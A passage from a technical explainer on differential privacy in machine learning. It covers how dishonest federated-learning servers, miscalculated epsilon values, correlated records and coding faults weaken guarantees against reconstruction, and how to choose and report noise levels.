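Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, showed that such a server can defeat distributed noise and secure aggregation together. The server fills a round with one real client and fake clients it controls. Secure aggregation still works as designed, but the server knows what the fake clients sent and can subtract it from the sum. This leaves the real client's update, protected only by that client's share of the noise.

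The attack works without breaking the cryptography because it violates the assumption that enough participants are real clients who add their noise. Clients can't check this assumption, because they communicate only through the server. The threat is plausible. Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers once put 189 artificial devices into the live training of Google's phone keyboard for a research project. A server could also run the attack in just a few rounds and train normally in the rest, which would make the attack hard to notice.

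In one experiment, each round had 50 participants with 20 CIFAR-10 images each, and the server had also altered the model so that individual images stood out in the gradients. With 49 fake clients, the server could separate 87 percent of the target's images from the others (the paper's text says 95 percent). With ten real clients, including the target, it could separate 40 percent, and with 40 real clients, zero percent. These figures don't measure how many images a person would recognise, since the separated images were still noisy. The server could reduce the noise by averaging, because the altered model often leaked several noisy copies of the same image.

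The noise in the main tests was weak. The total multiplier was 0.1 across 100 participants, which gives an ε of about 92 for one round even if everyone is honest. The target's share of the noise had a multiplier of about 0.01, which gives an ε above 5,000. If the total multiplier were 1, the target's share would have a multiplier of 0.1. An attacker with a shortlist of candidates would still nearly always pick the right one, but recovering a whole photograph would be much harder than in these tests.

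A server can also get around secure aggregation without fake clients by sending each client a different model, designed to keep the clients' updates separable in the sum. *ARES* combined this method with its own attack on rounds of ten clients and 320 images. The reconstructions had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 54 decibels, or a typical pixel error of 0.2 percent of the brightness range. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) reports that, despite secure aggregation, its attack could recover all the clients' data over enough rounds, but could not always identify which client the data came from.

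That *ARES* test used secure aggregation without noise. Boenisch and colleagues write that distributed noise can protect against an earlier version of the trick, because real clients add their shares of the noise even when the model makes their updates zero. Fake clients are therefore the greater threat when secure aggregation is combined with distributed noise.

### Making the noise harder to remove

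One remedy is for each client to add more noise. To guarantee a multiplier of 1 when only h clients are honest, each must add noise with a standard deviation of C/√h. This is 0.1C if all 100 clients are honest, 0.14C if half are, and C if the client trusts nobody else (h = 1), which makes local noise the extreme case of distributed noise.

Another option is to add the noise without relying on the clients. In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues knew of no protocol that would jointly add enough noise inside the encrypted sum, and they expected any that did to be too resource-intensive. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) has since described a system in which three servers combine shares of the noise and the updates, then compare fingerprints of the resulting model. If one server tampers with the sum, the fingerprints don't match. But each server holds two of the three shares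 of every secret, so any two servers could combine their shares and read the updates.

Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, instead add the noise inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it ran. In each round, randomly chosen clients check the proof before the sum is released. To pass off a forged proof, the server would have to get its own fake clients chosen as checkers, and the designers can keep the chance of success to about one in a hundred million. Clients must still trust the processor's maker, and Boenisch and colleagues warn that such hardware can leak information through side channels, such as timing.

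### What local noise costs

A client that adds noise with a standard deviation of C to its own message has a noise multiplier of 1 whatever the server does. For the 1-in-10,000 secret, the cap stays at 0.33 percent for that round even if every other client is fake. Boenisch and colleagues therefore advise people to take part only if they trust the server or protect themselves locally.

The client also has to count the rounds it joins. A server that selects the clients knows which rounds the target joined, so random sampling gives no extra protection against that server. A client that joins 25 rounds at σ = 1 has μ = 5, which raises the cap to 90 percent. Keeping μ at 1 would require σ = 5 in every round.

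Adding noise on each client makes the average update less accurate. If 100 clients each add noise with standard deviation C, the noise in the sum is 10C and the noise in the average is 0.1C. Adding the noise once to the sum would give C and 0.01C. In general, local noise makes the average √n times as noisy for n clients. *On Differentially Private Federated Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) corrected an earlier analysis that had counted one participant's noise variance instead of the total.

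Adding clients reduces the noise in the average, but slowly. Getting it back down to 0.01C takes 10,000 clients, the square of the original number. *Towards Robust Federated Analytics via Differentially Private Measurements of Statistical Heterogeneity* (2024) concludes that local noise is practical mainly for organisations with very many clients, such as Google, Apple and Microsoft.

*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites worst-case results from an earlier system with local noise. Compared with training without noise, model accuracy fell by 52 percent at a stated ε of 1, 27 percent at 5 and 24 percent at 10.

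A well-designed system can have a large local ε. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, points out that the same noise gives a central ε smaller by a factor of roughly √n. With 100 clients at a local multiplier of 1, ε is 4.4 against the server and about 0.34 against someone who sees only the sum. The rule is approximate and becomes inaccurate when ε is large. In the example above, the distributed noise gives an ε of 4.4 for the sum and 92 for one message, whereas the rule would predict 44. The ε values of two systems are comparable only if they are calculated for the same attacker.

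### The 2025 attack on local noise

You et al. claim that local differential privacy fails to stop a dishonest server from reconstructing training images. In their attack, the server adds layers to the victim's model that separate the images in a batch and black out the backgrounds. It then estimates the noise level from gradient entries that should be zero and filters out much of the noise.

At a stated ε of 10 and batches of 16 ImageNet pictures, the reconstructions had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.5 decibels and a structural similarity of 0.84. Random pixels scored 8.2 decibels, and none of the five earlier attacks exceeded 12.2. The paper gives these averages instead of a success rate. Most reconstructions showed the main subject, while some showed nothing recognisable. The scores overstate the quality of the reconstructions because they were compared with pictures whose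 backgrounds were already black, and matching those blank areas raises the scores.

The stated ε of 10 is far too low. With C = 10, the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.002. You et al. took their formula from earlier systems, including the one in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Wei, Li et al., 2019). It sets the standard deviation to 2cC/(mε), where m is the smallest number of examples any client holds, here 1,000. This is the classical formula, but ε = 10 is outside its valid range. They also set c = 1, while the attack's δ of 0.01 requires c to be at least 3.1. Even if the assumed sensitivity of 2C/m were right, the noise multiplier would be 0.1 and the true ε about 72.

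That sensitivity, which the *Venom* paper also gives, is correct only for an average of m gradients that are each clipped separately. You et al. instead clip the gradient of the whole batch, so a single example can change the message by C or more. The multiplier is therefore at most 0.0002, which puts ε above 12 million. An ε of 10 at this δ would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.5, more than 1,700 times what they used.

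The attack shows the problem with a formula that labels almost noiseless updates as private, but it is not evidence that local noise with a multiplier near 1 fails. You et al. found that a smaller ε or a larger batch made their attack less effective, and they expect local noise combined with secure aggregation to stop it.

### Protecting one example or a whole client

Even with a correct ε, a client may get less protection than it expects. Example-level protection hides the presence or content of one training example, while client-level protection hides everything a client contributed. If a client averages over 1,000 examples, noise with a multiplier of 1 for one example has a multiplier of 0.001 for the whole client. Cyffers warns that the choice of level can greatly change the reported ε without any change to the algorithm.

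The level a system provides depends on what it clips. If a client clips its whole update to C, as in the case with 100 clients, noise scaled to C protects all the client's data in that round, including each example. If the client instead clips each example's gradient to C and adds up the clipped gradients, the same noise protects only one example at a time.

Federated learning on phones usually needs client-level protection, because one person's examples can repeat the same secret. Suppose a home address appears in five of the messages used in a round. With example-level noise at σ = 1, the effective noise multiplier for the address is only 0.2. This raises the cap on an attacker's chance of recovering a 1-in-10,000 secret from 0.33 percent to 90 percent.

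Example-level protection often suits hospitals better, provided that each patient supplies one record, because the hospital already holds the data and its patients need protection from the server. Local noise also adds much less error with hospitals than with individual phones, because each hospital adds noise once to a sum over many patients. With ten hospitals of 1,000 patients each, local noise makes the average √10, or about 3.2, times as noisy as central noise would. If the same 10,000 people took part through their own phones, local noise would make the average 100 times as noisy as central noise would.

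Even so, *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) found that standard local noise markedly reduced diagnostic performance and often made training unstable, especially at small ε. An adaptive scheme was 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate than fixed noise under the same privacy limit.

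## What does the guarantee leave uncovered?

A correct ε limits how much one record can change the output of one computation. Attackers can also learn from patterns that hold for everyone, from other records about the same person, from other releases and from faults in the code. In NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) call the common pitfalls in applying the mathematics "privacy hazards". In the draft, Near and Darais (2023) put ε at the top of a pyramid because it depends on everything below it, from the choice of what counts as one record down to the security of the raw data.

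### Facts about a population

Suppose a study finds lung disease in 750 of 5,000 smokers and 50 of 5,000 non-smokers, and the researchers publish both counts with Gaussian noise at σ = 1. An insurer that knew of no link between smoking and lung disease would have put anyone's risk at 8 percent, the overall rate. It now puts the risk for Alice, a smoker, at 15 percent and raises her premium. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) uses a similar example to point out that this happens whether or not Alice took part in the study. Her record could change the estimated rate for smokers by only about 0.02 percentage points, no more than the noise typically does.

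Differential privacy permits this because it compares two situations in which the study takes place, one with Alice's data and one without. Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare what an observer with any prior beliefs would conclude from the real release and from one that uses a default value in place of Alice's record. For δ = 0, they prove that the probability the observer gives to any statement differs between the two cases by at most e^(2ε) − 1, or 0.22 at ε = 0.1. For δ above zero, as with Gaussian noise, they need δ to be below about ε²/n for n records, which is one in a million for 10,000 people at ε = 0.1. Above an ε of about 0.35, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out, so it is of little use at the values common in deep learning.

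A stricter rule, that no study may change anyone's beliefs about Alice, would forbid every useful study. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of an observer who thinks that everyone has two left feet. Any accurate statistics about feet will change what this observer believes about Alice's. Similarly, publishing the average nurse's salary reveals Alice's salary to a colleague who already knows that she earns $5,000 more than that average, even if she is not a nurse and nobody collected her data.

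This became a public dispute over the 2020 US Census. Kenny and colleagues predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. Their predictions seemed as accurate with differentially private census data as with the 2010 data, and they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that calling such a prediction a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack". They argued that the prediction reflects a statistical link between name, place and ethnicity, and can change when a person moves house.

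Inferences that the definition of differential privacy does not cover can still do harm. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*, note that researchers running a differentially private medical study cannot promise participants that their health insurance will cost the same afterwards. Where such inferences are the main worry, Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, suggest adding other protections, such as policies on how people may use the data.

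Facts about the population also affect the cap on reconstruction. Suppose an attacker thinks a patient's ten possible diagnoses are equally likely, so κ is 10 percent. A release with μ = 0.1 seems to cap the attacker's success at 12 percent. But if the release shows that 60 percent of patients with a visible rash have the same diagnosis, the attacker can guess correctly 60 percent of the time for patients with the rash whose records were not in the data. This does not contradict the proof, which assumes an attacker who already knows what the other records show. For that attacker, κ is 60 percent and the cap is 64 percent.

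### When several records hold the same secret

Each extra record that one person contributes to the same training step weakens that person's protection. Dong and colleagues prove that a μ-GDP mechanism is kμ-GDP for groups of k records. For one release at σ = 1, going from one record to five raises μ from 1 to 5, and ε from 4.4 to about 33 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

A reader cannot work out how well a group of records is protected from the published ε and δ alone. The conversion in Dwork and Roth turns an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record into (kε, ke^((k−1)ε)δ) for k records. With ε = 4.4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and k = 5, the new δ is about 2,200. Every mechanism satisfies a guarantee with a δ of 1 or more, so the converted guarantee promises nothing, although the Gaussian mechanism still gives the group some protection.

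The loss is smaller if the five records enter five different steps, because each step has fresh noise. Even if the attacker knows which steps they are, the total μ is √5, or about 2.2. If the attacker would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the secret, this caps the chance at 7 percent instead of 90. Random sampling at a low rate removes this advantage, because five copies are about five times as likely as one to put the secret into any given step. The normal approximation for long runs then gives five times the μ again.

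What counts as one record therefore matters as much as σ. Near and Darais describe a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. Suppose the stand publishes the total with noise that protects a single sale at σ = 1. Someone who knows about the other 22 sales can subtract them and learn the customer's purchases to within a cup or two. To protect the customer, the stand has to limit how many purchases it counts per person. For example, it could count at most ten, chosen at random, and add ten times as much noise.

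*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that deployments often protect either all of a user's data or only one day of it. Near and Darais warn that a daily limit does not protect habits. Suppose a taxi company publishes noisy counts of destinations every day for 30 days, with σ = 1 for one person's trips on one day. For a commuter who makes the same trip each day, μ reaches √30, or about 5.5. An attacker who could guess the destination once in 10,000 tries without the counts could identify it up to 96 percent of the time with them.

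Protecting whole users doesn't cover secrets that other people write down. Near and Darais point out that when one person's email describes somebody else, it is unclear whose privacy is at stake. Suppose eight friends each mention Alice's new phone number in messages that enter the same training step. If the noise protects one user at σ = 1, then μ for the phone number is 8. The cap on an attacker's chance of recovering the number is then above 99.9 percent, even if the chance of guessing it beforehand was one in a million. Limiting each user's contribution doesn't help, because each friend mentioned the number only once. Removing duplicate text can help, but it may miss reworded copies. It also makes whether one record is kept depend on another, which the privacy analysis has to take into account.

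Several records can reveal the same private fact without being copies of each other. Kazan and colleagues give the example of contagious disease, where it may not be reasonable to treat people's records as independent. Suppose Alice takes no part in a study, but the four people she lives with do, and either all five are infected or none are. The study's count of cases differs by four between the two possibilities. At σ = 1, an attacker who knows the other records and considers both possibilities equally likely would guess correctly 98 percent of the time whether Alice is infected. If only one record depended on her infection, the figure would be 69 percent.

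*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) explains that differential privacy limits the causal effect of Alice's decision to give her data, which stays small even when her record is correlated with those of her household. Limiting what observers come to believe about her requires a further assumption, such as that records are independent or that the adversary already knows everyone else's. *Relations among different privacy notions* (2019) proposes a version of the guarantee that accounts for correlation. It is simpler to treat the household as one unit and add enough noise for its largest possible size, but a developer can do this only if the data show who lives together.

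### Other releases from the same data

Separate Gaussian releases add up in the same way as training steps. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) gives the combined μ as the square root of the sum of the squared μ values. If a hospital trains a new model on the same records every month, each with μ = 1, the combined μ after a year is 3.5. The cap for the 1-in-10,000 secret rises from 0.33 percent to 40 percent. Taking the old models offline does not lower the cap, since someone may have kept copies.

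Most developers also train trial models to choose the learning rate, the clipping norm and other settings. If twenty trials use the private data and each has μ = 1, a safe combined bound is μ = √20, or about 4.5. Publishing only the best model may reveal less than publishing all twenty, but a claim of μ = 1 needs its own proof because the choice of the best model also depends on the data. If the developers choose by exact accuracy on private validation records, even 4.5 leaves out part of the privacy loss. Tuning on public data avoids the problem.

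Statistics published without noise have no finite μ, so their privacy loss cannot be added to that of noisy releases. Near and Darais explain that publishing an exact table does not weaken the guarantee of a noisy release from the same data, but the noisy release does not protect what the table reveals. Dwork and Roth show that two exact counts can be enough to expose one person. If a database reports how many people have the sickle cell trait and how many people not named X have it, subtracting the second count from the first shows whether X has the trait.

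An exact table can also raise κ, the attacker's chance of guessing the secret without the noisy release. If the table narrows the secret from 10,000 equally likely values to ten, the cap on the attacker's chance of success at μ = 1 rises from 0.33 percent to 39 percent.

The guarantee that Hsu and colleagues describe covers only events that a person's participation affects through the output. It does not cover disclosures that involve no release, such as a neighbour seeing Alice walk into the study clinic or a thief copying the raw records.

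### Faults in the code

The proofs for the Gaussian mechanism use real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers store a fixed number of binary digits. The gaps between the values a computer can represent are therefore wider for large numbers than for small ones, and these gaps can reveal the data.

Suppose a count is 0 or 1 depending on one record, and is released with Gaussian noise of σ = 1. In standard double precision, numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are multiples of 2⁻⁵⁴, and those between 0.5 and 1 are multiples of 2⁻⁵³. If the count is 0, the output is the noise itself, so about half of the outputs between 0.25 and 0.5 are odd multiples of 2⁻⁵⁴, provided the generator makes the last bit 0 or 1 equally often. If the count is 1, an output in that range requires noise between −0.75 and −0.5. That noise is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, so the output is too. An odd multiple of 2⁻⁵⁴ in that range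 therefore proves that the count was 0. Such outputs occur in 4.6 percent of releases when the count is 0, so δ is at least 0.046 however large ε is.

In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) demonstrated an attack on the Gaussian mechanism through its floating-point representation. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists work on such attacks and their remedies going back to 2012. By the end of 2023, most libraries designed for practical use had countermeasures, according to Near and Darais. The danger is greater in code that developers write themselves.

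Discrete Gaussian noise closes these gaps. The developer rounds each clipped gradient to a grid and draws noise only at grid points, with probabilities proportional to the height of the normal curve at each point. If the sampler uses exact arithmetic, every grid point is possible with or without the target record, and ρ is still 1/(2σ²). Rounding can lengthen a gradient slightly, so the sensitivity has to allow for it. With a million parameters and a grid spacing of one millionth of C, the increase is at most 0.05 percent of C.

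Discrete noise can still be vulnerable to timing attacks, which Jin and colleagues also studied. If the time a program takes to generate noise depends on the number it draws, someone who can measure that time learns something about the noise and can partly subtract it. Other parts of the software can leak information too. Near and Darais describe a database query that divides by zero only if a particular person is in the data, so the error message reveals their presence.

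The noise must also be unpredictable, so private training needs a cryptographically secure random-number generator and a secret seed. Suppose a program uses a 32-bit seed. An informed adversary can try all 4.3 billion or so possibilities, generating the noise for each and subtracting it, along with the known gradients, from the noisy sum. The right seed leaves the target's clipped gradient, whose length is at most C. For a model with a million parameters at σ = 1, a wrong seed leaves a remainder about 1,400 times as long as C, so the adversary can easily identify the right one and then invert the noiseless gradient. Researchers often publish their seeds so that others can repeat an experiment, which would make the search unnecessary.

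Other errors come from getting the sensitivity wrong, as with the ε of 10 that You et al. claimed for almost noiseless updates. Batch normalisation, a common step in image networks, can cause a similar error even when the code clips each gradient separately. It rescales each record's intermediate values using the batch's average and spread, so adding one record can change every other record's gradient before clipping. In a batch with 99 other records, each of their clipped gradients could in the worst case reverse, a change of 2C, and the new record adds C. The sum could then change by 199C, which reduces a nominal σ of 1 to an effective value of about 0.005. Normalising each record separately avoids this.

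One person's data can also affect other people's records before training begins. *Differential privacy in statistical agencies challenges and opportunities* (2025) lists weighting, adjustments for non-response and imputation (filling in missing values) among the steps agencies apply to survey data, and raises the question of which steps a privacy analysis can safely ignore. Imputation can't always be ignored. If a hospital fills gaps in four other patients' records by copying Alice's values, a change to her record can alter five records, and her μ can be five times the stated figure.

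### What an audit can establish

An audit runs a membership test on many models trained with a target record and many trained without it. Such audits exposed the shuffling gap and the leaks that Wang and colleagues found in four implementations. If the test has a false-positive rate of α and a false-negative rate of β, the trade-off function implies that

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β).

Suppose a developer claims μ = 1, and the auditors do 1,000 runs of each kind. If the test gives 5 percent false positives and 50 percent false negatives, μ must be at least 1.64. Allowing for sampling error, the 95 percent lower confidence bound is still about 1.4, so the claim is almost certainly false.

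Passing an audit is much weaker evidence. With 1,000 runs of each kind, even a membership test that makes no errors shows only that μ is at least about 5.4, so the audit cannot distinguish a weak guarantee from none. The audit may also use an attack that misses the fault. Noise generated from a 32-bit seed has nearly the right distribution, so an audit based on the usual inner-product scores would not detect the problem, but an attacker who tries every seed can remove the noise completely. If a fault affects only unusual records, such as one whose gradient overflows and escapes clipping, an audit with ordinary photographs will probably miss it.

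To confirm that a guarantee holds, someone has to check the proof and then check that the code does what the proof assumes. Near and Darais advise against custom implementations and recommend well-tested libraries, whose developers have already looked for many coding faults.

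## How should the noise multiplier be chosen and reported when reconstruction is the concern?

Even with a sound proof and correct code, a developer has to decide how much noise is enough. Researchers disagree about this most when the concern is reconstruction and everyone already knows whose records are in the data.

### The dispute over large ε

When membership is public, an attacker learns nothing by confirming it, and recovering a whole record takes far more information than confirming membership. For these reasons, Cyffers argues against dismissing an algorithm just because its ε is large.

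Her example is a survey that asks people to pick one of 3,790 emoji and replaces some answers at random. At ε = 1.1, the level of the old law-breaking survey, it would report the true emoji less than once in a thousand times. To report the truth 75 percent of the time, as the old survey does, it needs an ε of about 9.3. If all emoji are equally popular, an attacker who sees an answer at that ε can name the true emoji three times in four, up from once in 3,790. The comparison with the old survey makes 9.3 less alarming than it looks, since respondents can still deny their answers, but most of the secrecy is lost.

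Her stronger argument is that accepting only a small ε can lead developers to choose weaker protection. She cites an ImageNet classifier with 39 percent accuracy at ε = 8, when the best non-private models reach about 90 percent. To avoid that loss of accuracy, a developer may turn to a defence with no proof, such as InstaHide, which mixes training images together and has been broken by researchers, or may get a smaller ε by protecting less. Label differential privacy, for example, covers only the value the model predicts, such as whether a patient has a disease, and leaves the rest of the record exposed. A large ε for the whole record can therefore protect people better than a small ε for that value alone.

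The case against large ε starts from small and guessable secrets. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, calculated the ε at which a release can close at most 5 percent of the gap between the attacker's prior chance of success and certainty. The answer depends on the most guessable value of the secret (the last column follows from their formula):

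| Secret | ε needed at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Prior chance of the likeliest value |
|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 17.8 | 1 in a billion |
| Name in a company email | 2.37 | about 0.5% |
| Nine-digit password chosen by a person | 0.25 | about 19% |

At ε = 10, the bound rules out almost nothing for the most common password, even though a developer who tested a model with random numbers might conclude that this ε is safe.

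Failed attacks are also a poor basis for a threshold. Swanberg and colleagues note that values of ε from 10² to 10⁹ have stopped the best reconstruction attacks of their day, a range too wide to guide the choice of ε. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) calls that choice unfalsifiable because researchers can show that a value fails to stop one attack on one kind of data, but cannot refute it as a general choice. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that developers may use the term "differential privacy" to imply a guarantee that a large ε no longer gives. Developers also cannot add noise to a model after other people have copies of it.

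The cap on reconstruction, Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ), holds for every attack, including future ones, and the developer can choose κ to allow for a better-informed attacker. A large ε is defensible if the cap, computed with a cautious κ, is acceptable for the smallest secret whose reconstruction would cause harm. The failure of today's attacks is not enough to justify it.

### From a risk target to σ

The cap can be turned around to give the noise:

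1. Name the smallest secret whose disclosure would do serious harm, and decide what counts as a correct guess.
2. Estimate κ, the chance that a well-informed attacker guesses it without the release.
3. Set γ, the highest acceptable chance of success with the release. It has to be above κ.
4. Compute μ = Φ⁻¹(γ) − Φ⁻¹(κ).
5. Find the σ that keeps the whole run at or below this μ for the planned q and T.

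Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 records in 100 full-batch steps. The secret is the last four digits of a patient's phone number, and the attacker knows the rest, so κ is 1 in 10,000. The hospital accepts a γ of 1 percent. Then μ = −2.326 + 3.719 = 1.393. In a full-batch run μ = √T/σ, so σ = 10/1.393 ≈ 7.2.

If the attacker also knows one of the four digits, κ is ten times larger. Then μ = −2.326 + 3.090 = 0.764, and σ has to be 13.1 to keep the cap at 1 percent. If the hospital kept σ at 7.2, the cap would rise to 4.5 percent.

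| κ | μ for γ = 1% | σ for 100 full-batch steps | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.43 | 4.1 | 12.7 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.39 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.76 | 13.1 | 3.2 |

The same 1 percent limit can therefore mean an ε of 3 or of 13. In the table, planning for an attacker whose prior chance is a thousand times better takes about 3.2 times the noise. With 10,000 records in every step, even σ = 13.1 adds noise of only 0.0013C per coordinate to the average gradient, so this hospital may well be able to tolerate this much noise, though it probably could not with 200 records.

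The calculation assumes that each phone number appears in one record. If it could appear in five, σ would have to be five times as large.

With sampling there is no such simple formula. In *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration*, Kulynych and colleagues search for σ instead. Their program tries a value, uses a numerical accountant to compute the trade-off function for the planned q and T, and adjusts σ until the risk, 1 − f(κ), just meets the target γ. The 2022 image-classification run, with σ = 9.4 and μ = 1.57, would cap the risk at 1.6 percent, narrowly missing the hospital's target. Raising σ to roughly 10.6 would meet it.

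A tighter analysis can improve accuracy substantially. In their 2025 paper, Kulynych and colleagues needed about 20 percent less noise than the older Rényi-based analysis for the same stated risk. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to tell positive from negative film reviews, and allowed an attacker's chance of reconstruction to rise by at most 15 percentage points at any κ. Accuracy was 52 percent with the older analysis and 70 percent with theirs. The gain is so large partly because the target was strict (μ of about 0.38 for a Gaussian release), and 52 percent is barely better than guessing. A developer who uses the trade-off function already has this gain.

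That target limits the rise in percentage points, so it can leave rare secrets poorly protected. A "lottery" release that publishes each record in full with probability 15 percent meets the 15-point limit, yet an attacker after a one-in-a-million secret succeeds 15 percent of the time. A Gaussian release that also just meets the limit caps the same attacker's chance of success at six in a million. Kulynych and colleagues (2024) warn of a corresponding problem in membership inference, where choosing the noise according to the attacker's overall advantage can let more attacks succeed at low false-positive rates. It is safer to set the limit for the κ of the secret in question, and for larger values of κ too if other secrets matter.

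### Less noise from weaker assumptions

Some recent proposals use less noise, or report a smaller risk for the same noise, by assuming a weaker attacker or protecting against fewer changes to the dataset.

In July 2026, Margaryan and Gupta proposed Ball differential privacy, which makes a record hard to distinguish only from similar ones. The usual (ε, δ) inequality must hold whenever one record is replaced by another within a chosen distance r. The records are embeddings, lists of numbers that a public model computes from a text or picture. For simple models with a penalty on large weights, such a replacement moves the trained weights by at most Lr/(λn), where n is the number of records, λ is the strength of the penalty, and L measures how strongly a record affects the gradient. The noise needed for a given ε is proportional to r.

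This raised accuracy on seven benchmarks by 0.6 to 36 percentage points over ordinary differential privacy, at ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁶ and the smaller of two radii that Margaryan and Gupta highlight. But the same ε gives a weaker guarantee here for records that are far apart. For records 3r apart, μ can be three times as large. An attacker might learn that a patient's notes describe heart disease rather than a broken arm, but not be able to tell which of several similar heart patients they belong to.

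The distance they use also treats records with different labels as infinitely far apart, so the label, such as a diagnosis the model predicts, gets no protection. In their tests, reconstruction succeeded at similar rates under the two methods, but the ten candidates in each test all came from inside the protected ball, where Ball differential privacy should do well. Ball differential privacy suits cases where the broad type of record is public and only the details are private. The developer also has to choose r without looking at the private data, or protect that choice too.

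Swanberg and colleagues consider an attacker who is unsure about many people at once, with only a probability distribution for each. When δ = 0, they show that the number of correct guesses is no larger, in distribution, than the number of heads from a set of biased coins. If the attacker's prior chance for person i is p, that person's coin lands heads with probability

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

If 100 patients each have one of ten equally likely diagnoses, guessing gets ten right on average, and a release with ε = 1 can raise that average to at most 23. For a hospital worried about a mass leak, this limit on the average number of correct guesses is more useful than a limit for one patient.

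The bound assumes that the targets' data are independent, which fails for relatives or people who share an infection. The Gaussian version also adds a term proportional to the number of targets. To test how close attacks come to the bound, Swanberg and colleagues planted 100 secrets in the data for a GPT-2 model. With uniformly random secrets, the best possible attack on an idealised Gaussian release almost reached the bound. An attack on the finished model fell well short at ε = 10, perhaps because the attacker could not see the intermediate steps. Swanberg and colleagues caution against using such bounds as a general excuse for less privacy.

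*Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who knows how far a record would move the output but not in which direction. In the simplest case, with one number and an unknown sign, this lowers ε from 0.95 to 0.37 at δ = 10⁻⁴. The benefit grows with the number of coordinates. But the assumption fails for an attacker with a shortlist of candidates, who can compute the direction for each, so the smaller ε is a poor reason to lower σ.

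### Ways to report the guarantee

Most developers still publish one (ε, δ) pair. Cyffers defends this as a common format, since almost every other guarantee converts to it and only the order of magnitude of ε should matter. For reconstruction, the conversion can lose more than an order of magnitude. These are the caps that a reader could derive for a 1-in-10,000 secret in the 2022 image-classification run:

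| Reported guarantee | Cap on the attacker's success |
|---|---|
| ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 30% |
| μ = 1.57 | 1.6% |
| Operationally equivalent ε = 5.1 at a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴ | 1.6% |

Gomez and colleagues propose reporting μ together with an error they call regret, which is how far the true trade-off curve would have to shift down and to the left to lie on or below the reported one. For this run, regret is 0.1 percent with μ and 21.7 percent with the (ε, δ) pair. They regard μ as an essentially complete description when regret is below 1 percent, which they found for runs with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps. VaultGemma does not meet these conditions because its σ is 0.614.

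A regret of 1 percent is small next to a κ of 30 percent but 100 times as large as a κ of 1 in 10,000. The reported μ is still a safe bound for rare secrets, but it may be loose. A developer concerned with such secrets should also publish 1 − f(κ) or the full trade-off curve. The curve gives this value for every κ, but it is hard to compare at a glance, and a plot on linear axes hides the values at small κ.

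The operationally equivalent ε comes from Terada and colleagues. They take the highest detection rate g that the guarantee allows at a false-positive rate α, and find the ε that would allow the same rate with δ = 0:

ε_α = max{ln(g/α), ln((1 − α)/(1 − g))}.

For reconstruction, one can set α to κ and g to the cap. In the hospital example, the first term is larger, so ε_α = ln(0.01/0.0001) = 4.6, the logarithm of the hundredfold rise in the attacker's chance of success. This value is easy to interpret, but it holds only at the stated α. One cannot add such values over several releases, so the developer also has to publish the original guarantee.

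Terada and colleagues also show why one number can rank two mechanisms wrongly. They compare Gaussian and Laplace noise of the same variance. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the highest detection rate is 5.3 percent for Gaussian noise and 2.7 percent for Laplace. At a false-positive rate of 50 percent, the order reverses, with 76 percent for Gaussian and 82 percent for Laplace. Which noise protects better depends on how much the attacker already knows.

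For organisations that have a policy on ε and want one on μ, Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, suggest dividing ε by 5 to get μ, or by 3 if rare events can be ignored. This applies to pure ε (δ = 0), and their tables cover values up to 2. An ε of 1 becomes μ = 0.2. If an attacker initially has a 1-in-10,000 chance of guessing a secret, this μ caps the chance at 2.2 in 10,000, compared with 2.7 under the original policy. The rule is no longer cautious for secrets that are much harder to guess. For a random nine-digit number, matching ε = 1 would take a μ of about 0.165. The rule also carries over any flaws in the original policy, since it does not take into account what the secret is.

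The report should also state the type of noise. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2025) compares Gaussian noise with noise that changes only a gradient's direction. At matched Rényi guarantees, Gaussian noise gave better accuracy, while directional noise gave better protection against a gradient inversion attack. The paper proposes comparing mechanisms by Bayes' capacity, an upper bound on how much a release can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing a secret. The experiments used one established attack, so a better attack could change the ranking.

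### The minimum a report should state

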